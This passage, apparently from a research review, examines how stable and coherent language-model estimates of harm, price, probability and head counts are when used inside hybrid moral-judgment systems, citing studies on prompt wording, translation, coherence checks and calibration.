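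A model may change its answer even when the same question is repeated word for word, so the percentage of answers that change after rewording needs a baseline. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that an experiment with one answer per wording can mistake this sampling noise for an effect of the wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured both kinds of change on 2,939 Reddit dilemmas. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, but the models also gave a different verdict 4% to 13% of the time when the text was unchanged, so the edits had little or no detectable effect of their own.

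Retelling a dilemma from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above that baseline. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because although the facts stay the same, a reader may reasonably wonder what a first-person narrator has left out. A shift in an input estimate would more clearly be a fault, since the cost of a window doesn't depend on who is telling the story.

Changing the order of the answer options can affect a model's answers more than paraphrasing the question, even though the order carries no information. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models were acceptably consistent, by human standards, across alternative versions of the items, but their answers changed a great deal when the researchers reversed the order of the options. A designer who asks for "low, medium or high"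 should also try "high, medium or low".

Other studies find that wording has little effect. Messing measured the sources of uncertainty in the average safety rating of 141 responses from AI models. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty, the choice of language model to do the rating for 43.8%, and disagreement between those models about particular responses for another 16.7%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise found that the prompt contributed little variance compared with other sources.

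The two sets of results are compatible, because Messing's percentages describe an average. A wording that raises the rating of one response and lowers that of another has little effect on the mean rating of 141 responses. In the same data, random variation between repeated calls was large for individual responses but also contributed less than 0.5% to the uncertainty of the mean. A hybrid model usually judges one scenario at a time, so these differences do not cancel out.

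### Rewording inside a moral model

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence, although the language model in its system supplies labels rather than amounts. The system, COMETH, predicts whether people will blame, support or feel neutral about an act. A language model first reduces each of 300 scenarios to its main action, and a clustering program then groups the actions. The groups should match the six kinds of act in the data, such as stealing and euthanasia.

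Morlat and colleagues tried five prompts with three language models. They scored the groups with an index that equals 1 for a perfect match and is close to 0 for random grouping. The best prompt overall scored 0.75 with Mistral 7B, 0.79 with Llama 8B and 0.87 with Qwen 80B. Mistral scored 0.89 with its own best prompt. Prompts that asked for very short answers did worse with every model. For example, when asked for the action in one word, Llama turned "a doctor performs euthanasia on a terminally ill adult" into "administer", which leaves out the euthanasia.

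These prompts ask for different kinds of answer, so they aren't strict paraphrases. A designer would still have to choose one, and the choice affects every later step. In one of those steps, a language model lists features of the context, such as "late at night", and COMETH learns weights for them. COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, but varied considerably between runs. Morlat and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to the uneven quality of the features the language model extracted. A system that asks a language model for numbers would be exposed to instability in the same way.

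### The price of an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured the prices that six models put on inconvenience. In one scenario, the model assists a user who has just arrived for an appointment and is offered a partial refund for waiting another 60 minutes. The model must answer yes or no. They varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, asked five times at temperature 1 and fitted a logistic curve, which has the same shape as Hank's rule. The *price* is the refund at which the model accepts half the time. It resembles the payment an owner would demand for damage in the original Hank study, though the model never states it as a number.

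The table gives the price in euros for the basic English prompt and five variations.

| Model | English | First person | With reasoning | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 1.19 | under 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.82 | 4.41 | 1.51 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 2.49 | 3.23 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
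| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.93 | 0.55 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 6.74 | 10.50 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Language had the largest effects. Cedro and colleagues describe increases of up to about a hundredfold, and Llama's price rose even more, from under €1 in English to over €1,000 in Chinese. Llama had seemed the steadiest of the six models, giving the same price of €0.96 for an appointment with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, so testing it only in English would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o and Claude gave lower prices in Chinese than in English. The cost of living in countries that speak each language doesn't explain the pattern.

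When Cedro and colleagues resampled GPT-4o's answers, its price of €5.32 had a standard deviation of only €0.30, but putting the question in the first person cut the price by more than half. Repeating the prompt would not have exposed this sensitivity to wording. The first-person version does change the situation slightly, because the user asks for help with a decision instead of leaving it to an assistant. Asking for reasoning first is also more than a paraphrase by Messing's standard. The language results are the most worrying, because a translation is meant to preserve the question exactly.

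Other oddities were just as persistent. Some models rejected round sums, such as €10 or €100, in the middle of a range they otherwise accepted, and most undervalued or refused money that came with no inconvenience. Changing a single space turned one of Gemini's answers from yes to no at temperature zero. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Whatever the exact prices, a margin of error measured on one prompt, however narrow, applies only to that prompt.

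### Edits that change the meaning

An estimate can also be too stable. A 2023 study by Dillion and others found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios and people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) edited 30 of these scenarios to change their meaning while keeping most of the words. In one, changing a single letter turns cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him into cutting it off to "shave" him.

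A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B further trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments. The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not mistakes.

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | Centaur |
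|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between original and edited items | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with people, original items | | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with people, edited items | | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Average change in rating (points) | 2.20 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the edited items almost the same as the originals. The average ratings for five items show edits it failed to respond to, and one case where it did respond.

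| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Leaving children in a car on a hot day for two hours → two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Lashing a pony with a whip → a blade of grass | −1.96 → −1.10 | −3.58 → −3.56 |
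| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

The car and pony edits matter most for hybrid models, because they reduce the harm and change nothing else in the story. If the severity estimate didn't reflect them, the rule would treat a trivial harm as nearly as serious as the original one. But Schröder and colleagues asked how ethical the act was, and a model might do better if asked directly how badly the pony was hurt.

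Some of the edited items are bizarre, and people disagreed about them more. On the item about prisoners, the standard deviation of people's answers rose from 2.19 to 2.93. But nearly 190 people rated each version, so the averages are precise to about 0.2 points, and noise in the human ratings can't explain gaps of three or four points. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur, because their correlations between original and edited items were not significantly higher than people's after a correction for multiple comparisons. Both still matched people's ratings much less closely on the edited items. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar text more than from similar meaning. The study covered four models, none of them recent, so its result may not hold for all models, but it is a good reason to run the test on any new one.

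Repeating the question would not have revealed this failure either. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings of the "shave" item had a standard deviation of only 0.17, but their mean was 4.3 points below people's.

### Shifts in verdicts

Two studies from 2026 altered moral scenarios and measured the change in the final verdict. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional passages before a dilemma, such as a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. The passages were irrelevant to the dilemma, so they should not have changed the verdict. After unpleasant passages, the small model Llama-3.2-3B became more than 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the moral action in clear-cut cases. Much of that drop came from adding any text at all, because unpleasant passages lowered the figure by at most a little over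 10 points compared with neutral ones. GPT-4.1 mostly showed no detectable change.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed moral scenarios in ways that may well justify a different verdict. They spelled out the good consequences of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or turned strangers into family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The verdicts of 132 people surveyed also shifted, by 8 points for consequences, 11 for suffering and 12 for family. Most models responded most strongly to consequences. Models that agreed with people about the original scenarios didn't necessarily shift on the same scenarios as people did.

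Neither study shows what happened to the estimates behind the verdicts. Changing "hostages" to "your family" should not change an estimate of how many people will die, but it should change the verdict under a rule that gives extra weight to relatives. When a model answers in one step, readers can't tell whether it changed its estimate of the harm or the weight it gave that harm. Verdicts can also match when the estimates behind them differ. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), models broadly reproduced people's judgments of whistleblowers but attributed kinder and less hostile motives to them than people did. Testing verdicts therefore can't replace testing each estimate.

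### Averaging over samples and wordings

The usual remedy for an unstable estimate is to average several answers. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose the ratings of a set of scenarios have three independent sources of variance. Lasting differences between scenarios contribute 4, the way a particular wording raises or lowers the rating of a particular scenario contributes 1, and random sampling contributes 1. With k wordings and n calls in total per scenario, spread evenly over the wordings,

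reliability = 4 / (4 + 1/k + 1/n)

| Calls for each scenario | Calculation | Reliability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Ten samples of one wording | 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.1) | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Ten wordings, one sample each | 4 / (4 + 0.1 + 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The typical error is the square root of the sum of the last two terms in the denominator. Ten calls cost the same whether they use new wordings or repeat one, but new wordings reduce both wording error and sampling error, while repeats reduce only sampling error. With one wording, reliability can't rise above 0.80 (4/5), however many times a researcher repeats it. Two wordings sampled once each already reach 0.80. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) gives a fuller formula of this type, with a separate term for the number of models.

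The calculation shows the limits of a common stopping rule, which is to keep sampling until the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends no more than 0.2 points either way. *A validity-guided workflow* offers this rule as one option. With a sampling variance of 1, the rule takes about 96 calls, but the resulting interval leaves out the wording error, which still has a standard deviation of 1. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored choices like wording were 53% to 70% too small.

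One extreme answer can distort a mean price. Across Cedro and colleagues' eleven prompts, Llama's mean price for an hour's wait is €92, while the median is €0.96. Ten of the prices were below €7, but the price from the Chinese prompt was high enough to dominate the mean. A median or an average of logarithms is safer when answers span several orders of magnitude, but neither explains why one prompt gave such a different answer.

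Averaging can't remove systematic error, and the reliability formula doesn't detect it. If a model always overprices glass and underprices paint, the formula counts those errors as real differences between scenarios, which have a variance of 4 here. Suppose that only 3 of the 4 reflects true differences and the other 1 is persistent error, unrelated to the truth. The correlation between the estimates and the truth is then √(3/6) = 0.71 for one call, √(3/4.2) = 0.85 for ten wordings, and at most √(3/4) = 0.87 for any number of wordings. Without persistent error, the reliability of 0.95 for ten wordings would imply a correlation of √(4/4.2) = 0.98.

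The gain from averaging repeated scores can be modest. When GPT-4o-mini scored academic papers, a single score had a rank correlation of 0.396 with the study's standard of quality, and the average of five scores had a correlation of 0.482. Given the single-score reliability of 0.417, the average should have had a correlation of about 0.54 if repeated scores differed only by random noise. With 230 papers, the shortfall could be due to chance.

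Some errors persist however the question is worded. A model may always omit the same harm, give the same estimate after an edit that should change it, or give probabilities that don't add up. Ten English wordings may also share errors specific to English. Using several language models can cancel errors specific to one of them, which helps considerably if they disagree as much as Messing's did, but it can't cancel errors that they all learned from similar text. If some of the ten wordings ask for the repair bill and others for the payment an owner would demand, their average may be precise but doesn't estimate either amount.

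## Checking whether probability estimates fit together

Suppose a chemical plant has a siren that warns its neighbours of a leak, and a hybrid model must judge whether the owners may put off repairing it. The combination rule uses the probability that a leak will injure someone. Nobody can check an estimate of 40% before a leak happens, and a single leak would be little evidence of whether the estimate was accurate. But a researcher can ask the language model several related questions and check whether the answers could all be right. If they couldn't, she can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true probability.

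### The rules of probability

Let X be the event that a leak injures someone and z the event that the siren works. P(X | z) is the probability of an injury if the siren works. Coherent estimates obey these rules, among others:

- *Complement rule:* P(z) + P(not z) = 1. If the siren has a 70% chance of working, it has a 30% chance of failing.
- *Conjunction rule:* P(X and not z) can't be larger than P(X) or P(not z). A failed siren together with an injury can't be more likely than a failed siren.
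- *Law of total probability:* P(X) = P(z) · P(X | z) + P(not z) · P(X | not z).

Suppose a model answers in separate chats that P(z) = 0.7, P(X | z) = 0.2 and P(X | not z) = 0.6. These answers imply that P(X) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the model answers 0.40 when asked for P(X) directly, the gap is eight percentage points. Researchers often measure this gap, called the *residual*, in log-odds, defined as log(p / (1 − p)). In this example the residual is −0.405 − (−0.754), or about 0.35. In log-odds, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 33% to 50%. This suits the study of harm, because doubling a small risk doubles the expected harm.

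Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Suppose a model gives a siren a 0.7 chance of working and a 0.4 chance of failing. A bettor can sell the model two tickets at those odds, one that pays 50 cents if the siren works and one that pays 50 cents if it fails. She collects 35 + 20 = 55 cents and pays out 50 whatever happens, for a profit of 5 cents. The profit in dollars also equals the smallest correction that makes the probabilities coherent, which is to lower each by 0.05.

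That correction also slightly improves accuracy. With 0.7 and 0.4, the squared errors add up to 0.25 if the siren works and 0.85 if it fails. With 0.65 and 0.35, they add up to 0.245 and 0.845. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, cite a proof that every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative closer to the truth. But a model that answers 50% to all the siren questions above also satisfies the complement rule and the law of total probability, even if its answers don't depend on the scenario at all.

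### Human-like errors in earlier models

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent set of probabilities. Two of them are:

Z₁ = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z₃ = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

In people's answers, sums like Z₁, which add and subtract equally many terms, averaged near zero. Sums like Z₃, which have one extra positive term, averaged above zero, and sums with two extra positive terms averaged about twice as high. The language models' answers followed a similar pattern.

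The *Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of human judgment, offers an explanation. It assumes that a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event occurs in them and combines the count with a prior belief that favours middling probabilities. The average judgment is then

average judgment = N / (N + 2β) · θ + β / (N + 2β)

where θ is the person's underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, the average judgment is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every answer towards one half. The extra 0.1s cancel in Z₁, but one is left over in Z₃.

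Errors can cancel in the complement rule. If a judge reports 0.8θ + 0.1 for an event whose true probability is θ, and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 for the event not happening, the two estimates always add up to 1. This judge would report a 0.1% chance of disaster as about 10%, and the complement rule would not detect the error.

Zhu and Griffiths also repeated each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their mean was near one half and least when it was near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against mean has the shape of an upside-down U. People's repeated judgments show the same shape, and the Bayesian Sampler predicts it:

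variance = N / (N + 2β)² · θ(1 − θ)

With the same N and β, the standard deviation is 0.14 when θ is 0.5 and 0.06 when θ is 0.05. A small estimate may therefore look steady only because answers near zero have little room to vary.

The larger models' estimates were more coherent and less variable. Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that training a model to predict the next word makes it do something like the Bayesian Sampler's inference. They say a rival theory, in which random noise distorts coherent probabilities, fits their data about equally well.

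GPT-5's probability estimates fit together much better than people's in a more recent comparison. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) used 553 people's estimates of the chances that Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win particular states in 2020. They gave GPT-5 the same questions, along with each person's age, gender, education and state. The two candidates' chances of winning a state should add up to about 100%. People's estimates missed that total by 25 percentage points on average, and GPT-5's missed it by less than 0.01. People broke the conjunction rule, which says that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, in 58.5% of the relevant judgments, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.

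The complement result may overstate GPT-5's consistency, because each prompt included the seven most recent questions and GPT-5's answers to them. The six questions about a single candidate in a single state came first, so GPT-5 may have been able to estimate Trump's chance in Ohio by subtracting its earlier figure for Biden from 100.

### Potash's test of seven recent models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked every question in a separate chat, so a model couldn't see its other answers. It used short artificial records to test whether the answers followed the law of total probability. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The records show how often each source has been right, and the model has to infer whether one of them is careful (right 85% of the time) or careless (right 55% of the time). The correct answers are a 26% chance that the source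 is careful, an 11% chance of closure if it is and a 37% chance if it isn't, which together give a 31% chance of closure.

Other items involve diagnosing a faulty pump or judging a claim that is true only if several smaller claims are all true. Some versions state every probability, while others use phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". The verbal versions are more like moral scenarios, which rarely include numbers.

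Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Residuals in the table are in log-odds. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model generates while working towards its answer.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 0.30 | 16,900 |
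| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 0.64 | 1,100 |

\* The 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

On the ordinary probability scale, the average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The invented siren answers, with a residual of 0.35, are about as incoherent as Haiku's answers are on average.

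To separate unstable answers from persistent incoherence, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". He then calculated

noise² = average over items of the variance of the three residuals

persistent² = average over items of (mean of the three residuals)² − noise² / 3

The subtraction removes the noise that remains in an average of three. An item with residuals of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 has incoherence that is all noise, while one with residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has mostly persistent incoherence. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but GLM's came mostly from noise, so averaging over wordings should help GLM more. The persistent residuals mostly differed in size and direction from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate wouldn't remove them. These figures are imprecise. The interval for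 Opus's persistent part runs from 0 to 0.14, which includes GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate.

When simple records stated every number, no model's mean residual was above 0.055. The verbal pump items were only slightly harder for most models, with residuals of 0.08 for Gemini and 0.11 for Haiku. On the verbal items about claims with several parts, their residuals rose to 0.64 and 0.80. Haiku also had difficulty with these claims even when they included every number, with a residual of 0.38. Many accidents have a similar structure. For example, an injury might require the siren to fail, the wind to blow towards the houses and nobody to phone the neighbours.

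Larger residuals went with larger errors. Within each model, the rank correlation between residual size and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because two figures far apart can't both be close to the truth. A designer could still use the residual to flag doubtful estimates without knowing the true values.

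A large residual doesn't show whether the direct answer or the one calculated from the parts is more accurate. In these cases, Gemini's direct answers were usually less accurate, while Haiku and DeepSeek did worse when Potash calculated the answer from the parts. Across all comparisons, the calculated answer was closer to the truth only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. Splitting a question into parts can therefore reveal errors, but doesn't reliably correct them.

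Longer reasoning didn't go with more coherent estimates either. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and DeepSeek, which used by far the most, came third. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. No model's estimates were more or less coherent under the wording that drew out more reasoning. But he did not vary the amount of reasoning directly, so making a model reason longer might still help.

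A few items were about what would happen if someone intervened. SafetyAnalyst poses this kind of question when it supposes that an AI complies with a request. The models were almost always right, but on one item DeepSeek and GLM confused the effect of an action with what usually accompanies it. DeepSeek gave a 67% chance that a battery would keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, but the correct answer was 60.5%. The 67% was the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, many of which came from a better production line. Similarly, plants that put off siren repairs may have more injuries partly because they neglect other things too.

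Potash's study is a single-author preprint, and its comparisons between models are based on 95 artificial items. It also provides little evidence about rare disasters, because he kept the correct answers between 0.1 and 0.9 and treated any response below 0.01 as 0.01. If a model's separate answers imply a 0.1% chance of injury and its direct answer is 2%, the true residual is 3.0, but his method would give 0.7.

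### Separate questions and joint questions

The way a researcher asks for probabilities also affects whether they add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two models on 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. Jev returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model. When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Qwen's, measured as the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer, added up to 0.71.

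With this method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out, the average difference fell to 0.122. A coherence result therefore applies to a model as questioned by a particular method, not to the model alone.

A designer who needs a likelihood label should ask one question, whether a harm's likelihood is low, medium or high, because a separate yes-or-no question for each label may give probabilities that don't add up to 1. But forcing the probabilities to add up doesn't make them right. When Li, He and Li asked Jev to choose among the labels, its probabilities always added up to 1, yet they differed from those it gave for the yes-or-no questions by 0.09 on average.

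Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect of asking about events together. They asked 15 models about 14 related events concerning a stock's next-day return, such as whether it would be within a certain range. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per dollar staked. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared difference between the probability and what happened) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were generally also more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

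Further tests used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made it less coherent. Averaging five answers to the same question helped little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence.

Asking about the siren, the injury and their combinations together would therefore be an easy way to improve a hybrid model. But a language model given all the questions at once may make its numbers add up without estimating any of them more accurately. A designer who wants to use incoherence as a warning should ask some of the questions separately.

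### Calibration against real events

When outcomes are known, researchers can check whether forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. To calculate the usual measure, the *expected calibration error*, they group similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

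*Do Your Own Research* (2026) measured this error on 265 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Training a small open model to search for evidence and make forecasts reduced its error from 0.185 to 0.128, below that of every leading commercial model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. Even the best model was off by about 13 percentage points on average. Some of that error is due to chance, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still score about 0.06 with ten groups of about 26 questions and forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1.

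Model estimates can also be compared with market odds. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four leading models bet on 104 football matches played after their training ended. Every model lost money when it bet against the market, which suggests that the market odds were usually more accurate when the two disagreed.

Estimates can be much more accurate when the model has data on similar cases. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of experts simulated by language models estimated how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity tests, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the panels saw other agents' results on the same tests, so the task was closer to filling a gap in a table than to forecasting from a story. For the siren, the equivalent would be to include the failure records of similar sirens in the prompt.

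### Rare disasters

Calibration tests are weak for rare harms because so few of them happen. If 265 independent harms each have a 0.1% chance, there is a 77% chance that none occurs. If each has a 0.5% chance, there is still a 26% chance that none occurs, so a test of this size can't reliably distinguish the two cases. Large relative errors on rare harms also have little effect on the usual measures. If a model gives 1% to every harm with a true chance of 0.1%, its estimates are ten times too high, but this adds only 0.009 to its calibration error.

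The closest evidence on extreme events concerns the range of outcomes that models forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested up to 30 models by giving them the early part of a series of numbers and asking for five points on the range of future values, including the value that the outcome has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Some series came from simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought cases down. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks tended to make worse long-range forecasts for these series (rank correlation −0.62), but better ones for series that grew linearly before a similar drop (+0.61).

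The more capable models recognised the exponential growth and extended it too far, so their upper limits were much too high once growth stopped. The same pattern appeared with real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave a median about seven million times the eventual value. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

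Simple yes-or-no questions would not have revealed this problem. In a simulated strategy game, the more capable models were better at predicting outcomes such as whether a treasury would grow, but worse at estimating the range of its future size. A good record on questions like "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?" is therefore weak evidence that a model can estimate the worst case sensibly. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had broken down, so those results don't show how often such failures occur. The measles data were not selected this way and covered 35 consecutive seasons. None of these tests asked for the probability of a rare disaster, and a model that sets its upper limits too high during an epidemic might still underestimate the chance that one begins.

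When a model with 32 billion parameters diagnosed diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), its calibration error rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. This error concerns the model's confidence in its own diagnosis, not its estimate of how likely a disease is, so the result is only an analogy for the probability estimates discussed here.

Coherence checks are more useful here because researchers can run them before a disaster happens. Andrews and Sarkar applied theirs to stock returns up to ten years in the future, and a researcher could check estimates of a rare harm in the same way. If a model estimates a 1% chance that a siren fails, a 10% chance of an injury if it fails, and no chance of an injury otherwise, the overall chance of an injury should be 0.1%. If the model estimates that overall chance directly as 2%, which is 20 times as high, at least one of its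 estimates must be badly wrong.

### What coarse likelihood labels lose

SafetyAnalyst calls any chance below 30% "low", so a 25% chance of injury and a 0.1% chance get the same label and weight. Among 1,000 similar cases, a 25% chance would lead to about 250 injuries and a 0.1% chance to one. No single number represents both well. A weight equivalent to 15%, the middle of the band, is 150 times too high for the 0.1% chance. The midpoint between the two chances on a logarithmic scale, about 1.6%, is 16 times too high for the 0.1% chance and 16 times too low for the 25% chance. Fitting the weight to human judgments produces a compromise for the cases in the training data, but it can't restore the difference between the two chances.

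The loss grows when a rule adds up many effects. If ten independent harms each have a 25% chance of causing an injury, the chance of at least one injury is 94%, compared with 1% if each harm has a 0.1% chance. SafetyAnalyst gives both lists the same score if the harms are otherwise alike.

Labels also hide incoherence. In the siren example, the direct answer of 0.40 and the implied answer of 0.32 are both "medium", so they appear to agree. The 0.32 is the sum of 0.14, the probability that the siren works and an injury occurs, and 0.18, the probability that the siren fails and an injury occurs. Both are "low", but their sum is "medium". Other pairs of "low" probabilities have a "low" sum, so the labels of two probabilities don't always determine the label of their sum. Labels still allow some checks. An event and its opposite can't both be "low" or both be "high", and the probability that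 several events all happen can't have a higher label than the probability of any one of them.

Coarse labels are easier for people to check than numerical estimates, and small fluctuations in an estimate rarely change them. They also avoid false precision if a model can't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. A designer could keep these advantages and lose less information by dividing the "low" band at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. That would help only if the model can place harms in the right bands, which the studies of calibration and coherence described here do not test.

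## Changing the size of the harm, the number of people and the response scale

For a story about a chemical leak, the combination rule may need the number of people affected as well as a probability. Accounting for that number can involve three different tasks, and a language model can do one well and another badly. If the story says that 300 people live beside the plant, the model only has to read the number. If the story mentions "a housing estate", the model has to estimate how many people live there. If the rule takes a single figure for total harm, the model also has to judge how much worse 300 injuries are than 30.

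### Reading and estimating head counts

Hybrid models rely on language models to copy numbers out of a text, as when GPT-4 extracted the stranger's offer from Hank's story. This is probably the easiest task, but there appear to be no published error rates for copying numbers of people out of moral scenarios. The closest evidence is about whether a stated number affects the verdict. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed in a set of dilemmas and fitted a line to each model's likelihood of acting. A steeper line means that the likelihood rises more as the ratio increases.

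Several models had a clear slope when they read the dilemma as text, but their slopes fell close to zero when they saw it as an image. Gemini-2.5-flash had a steep slope in both cases, and LLaVA-v1.6-34B had almost none in either. A flat slope on images could mean that the model misread the picture, or that it read the numbers correctly and gave them no weight. A researcher could find out which by asking the model to write down both head counts before it answers.

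No published study appears to test whether a language model can estimate an unstated head count inside a moral model. SafetyAnalyst has no such input, and the fishing story largely reveals how many people want the hook. The epidemic forecasts that Merrill and colleagues studied come closest, but those models could extend earlier case numbers, which a story about a leak wouldn't include.

A direct test would be fairly simple: a researcher could take reports of real accidents, remove the number of people hurt and ask the model to estimate it. The accidents should be recent, because a model may have memorized the tolls of famous ones. The researcher would also have to define "affected". A leak might send 4 people to hospital, make 60 cough and keep 2,000 indoors, so two defensible answers could differ by a factor of 500 even if the model made no mistake.

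### Rating sums of money alone and together

Researchers have done more work on how a model's ratings change as a stated amount grows, though the clearest results are about money. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble. The scale ran from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They ran each model 30 times and fitted a power curve to the ratings from each run:

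strength of feeling = β · x^ρ

Here x is the sum in pounds, β is the strength of feeling about £1, and ρ is the exponent, which sets how fast the feeling grows with the sum. If ρ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the rating hardly depends on the sum.

Nine chat models had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37 when they rated each sum in a separate prompt. Two of them, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The table shows what these values mean.

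| Exponent | Where it occurred | Rating grows by, if the sum doubles | Rating grows by, from £0.20 to £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lowest, rated alone | × 1.01 | × 1.04 |
| 0.37 | Highest, rated alone | × 1.29 | × 4.5 |
| 0.87 | Lowest, rated together | × 1.83 | × 35 |
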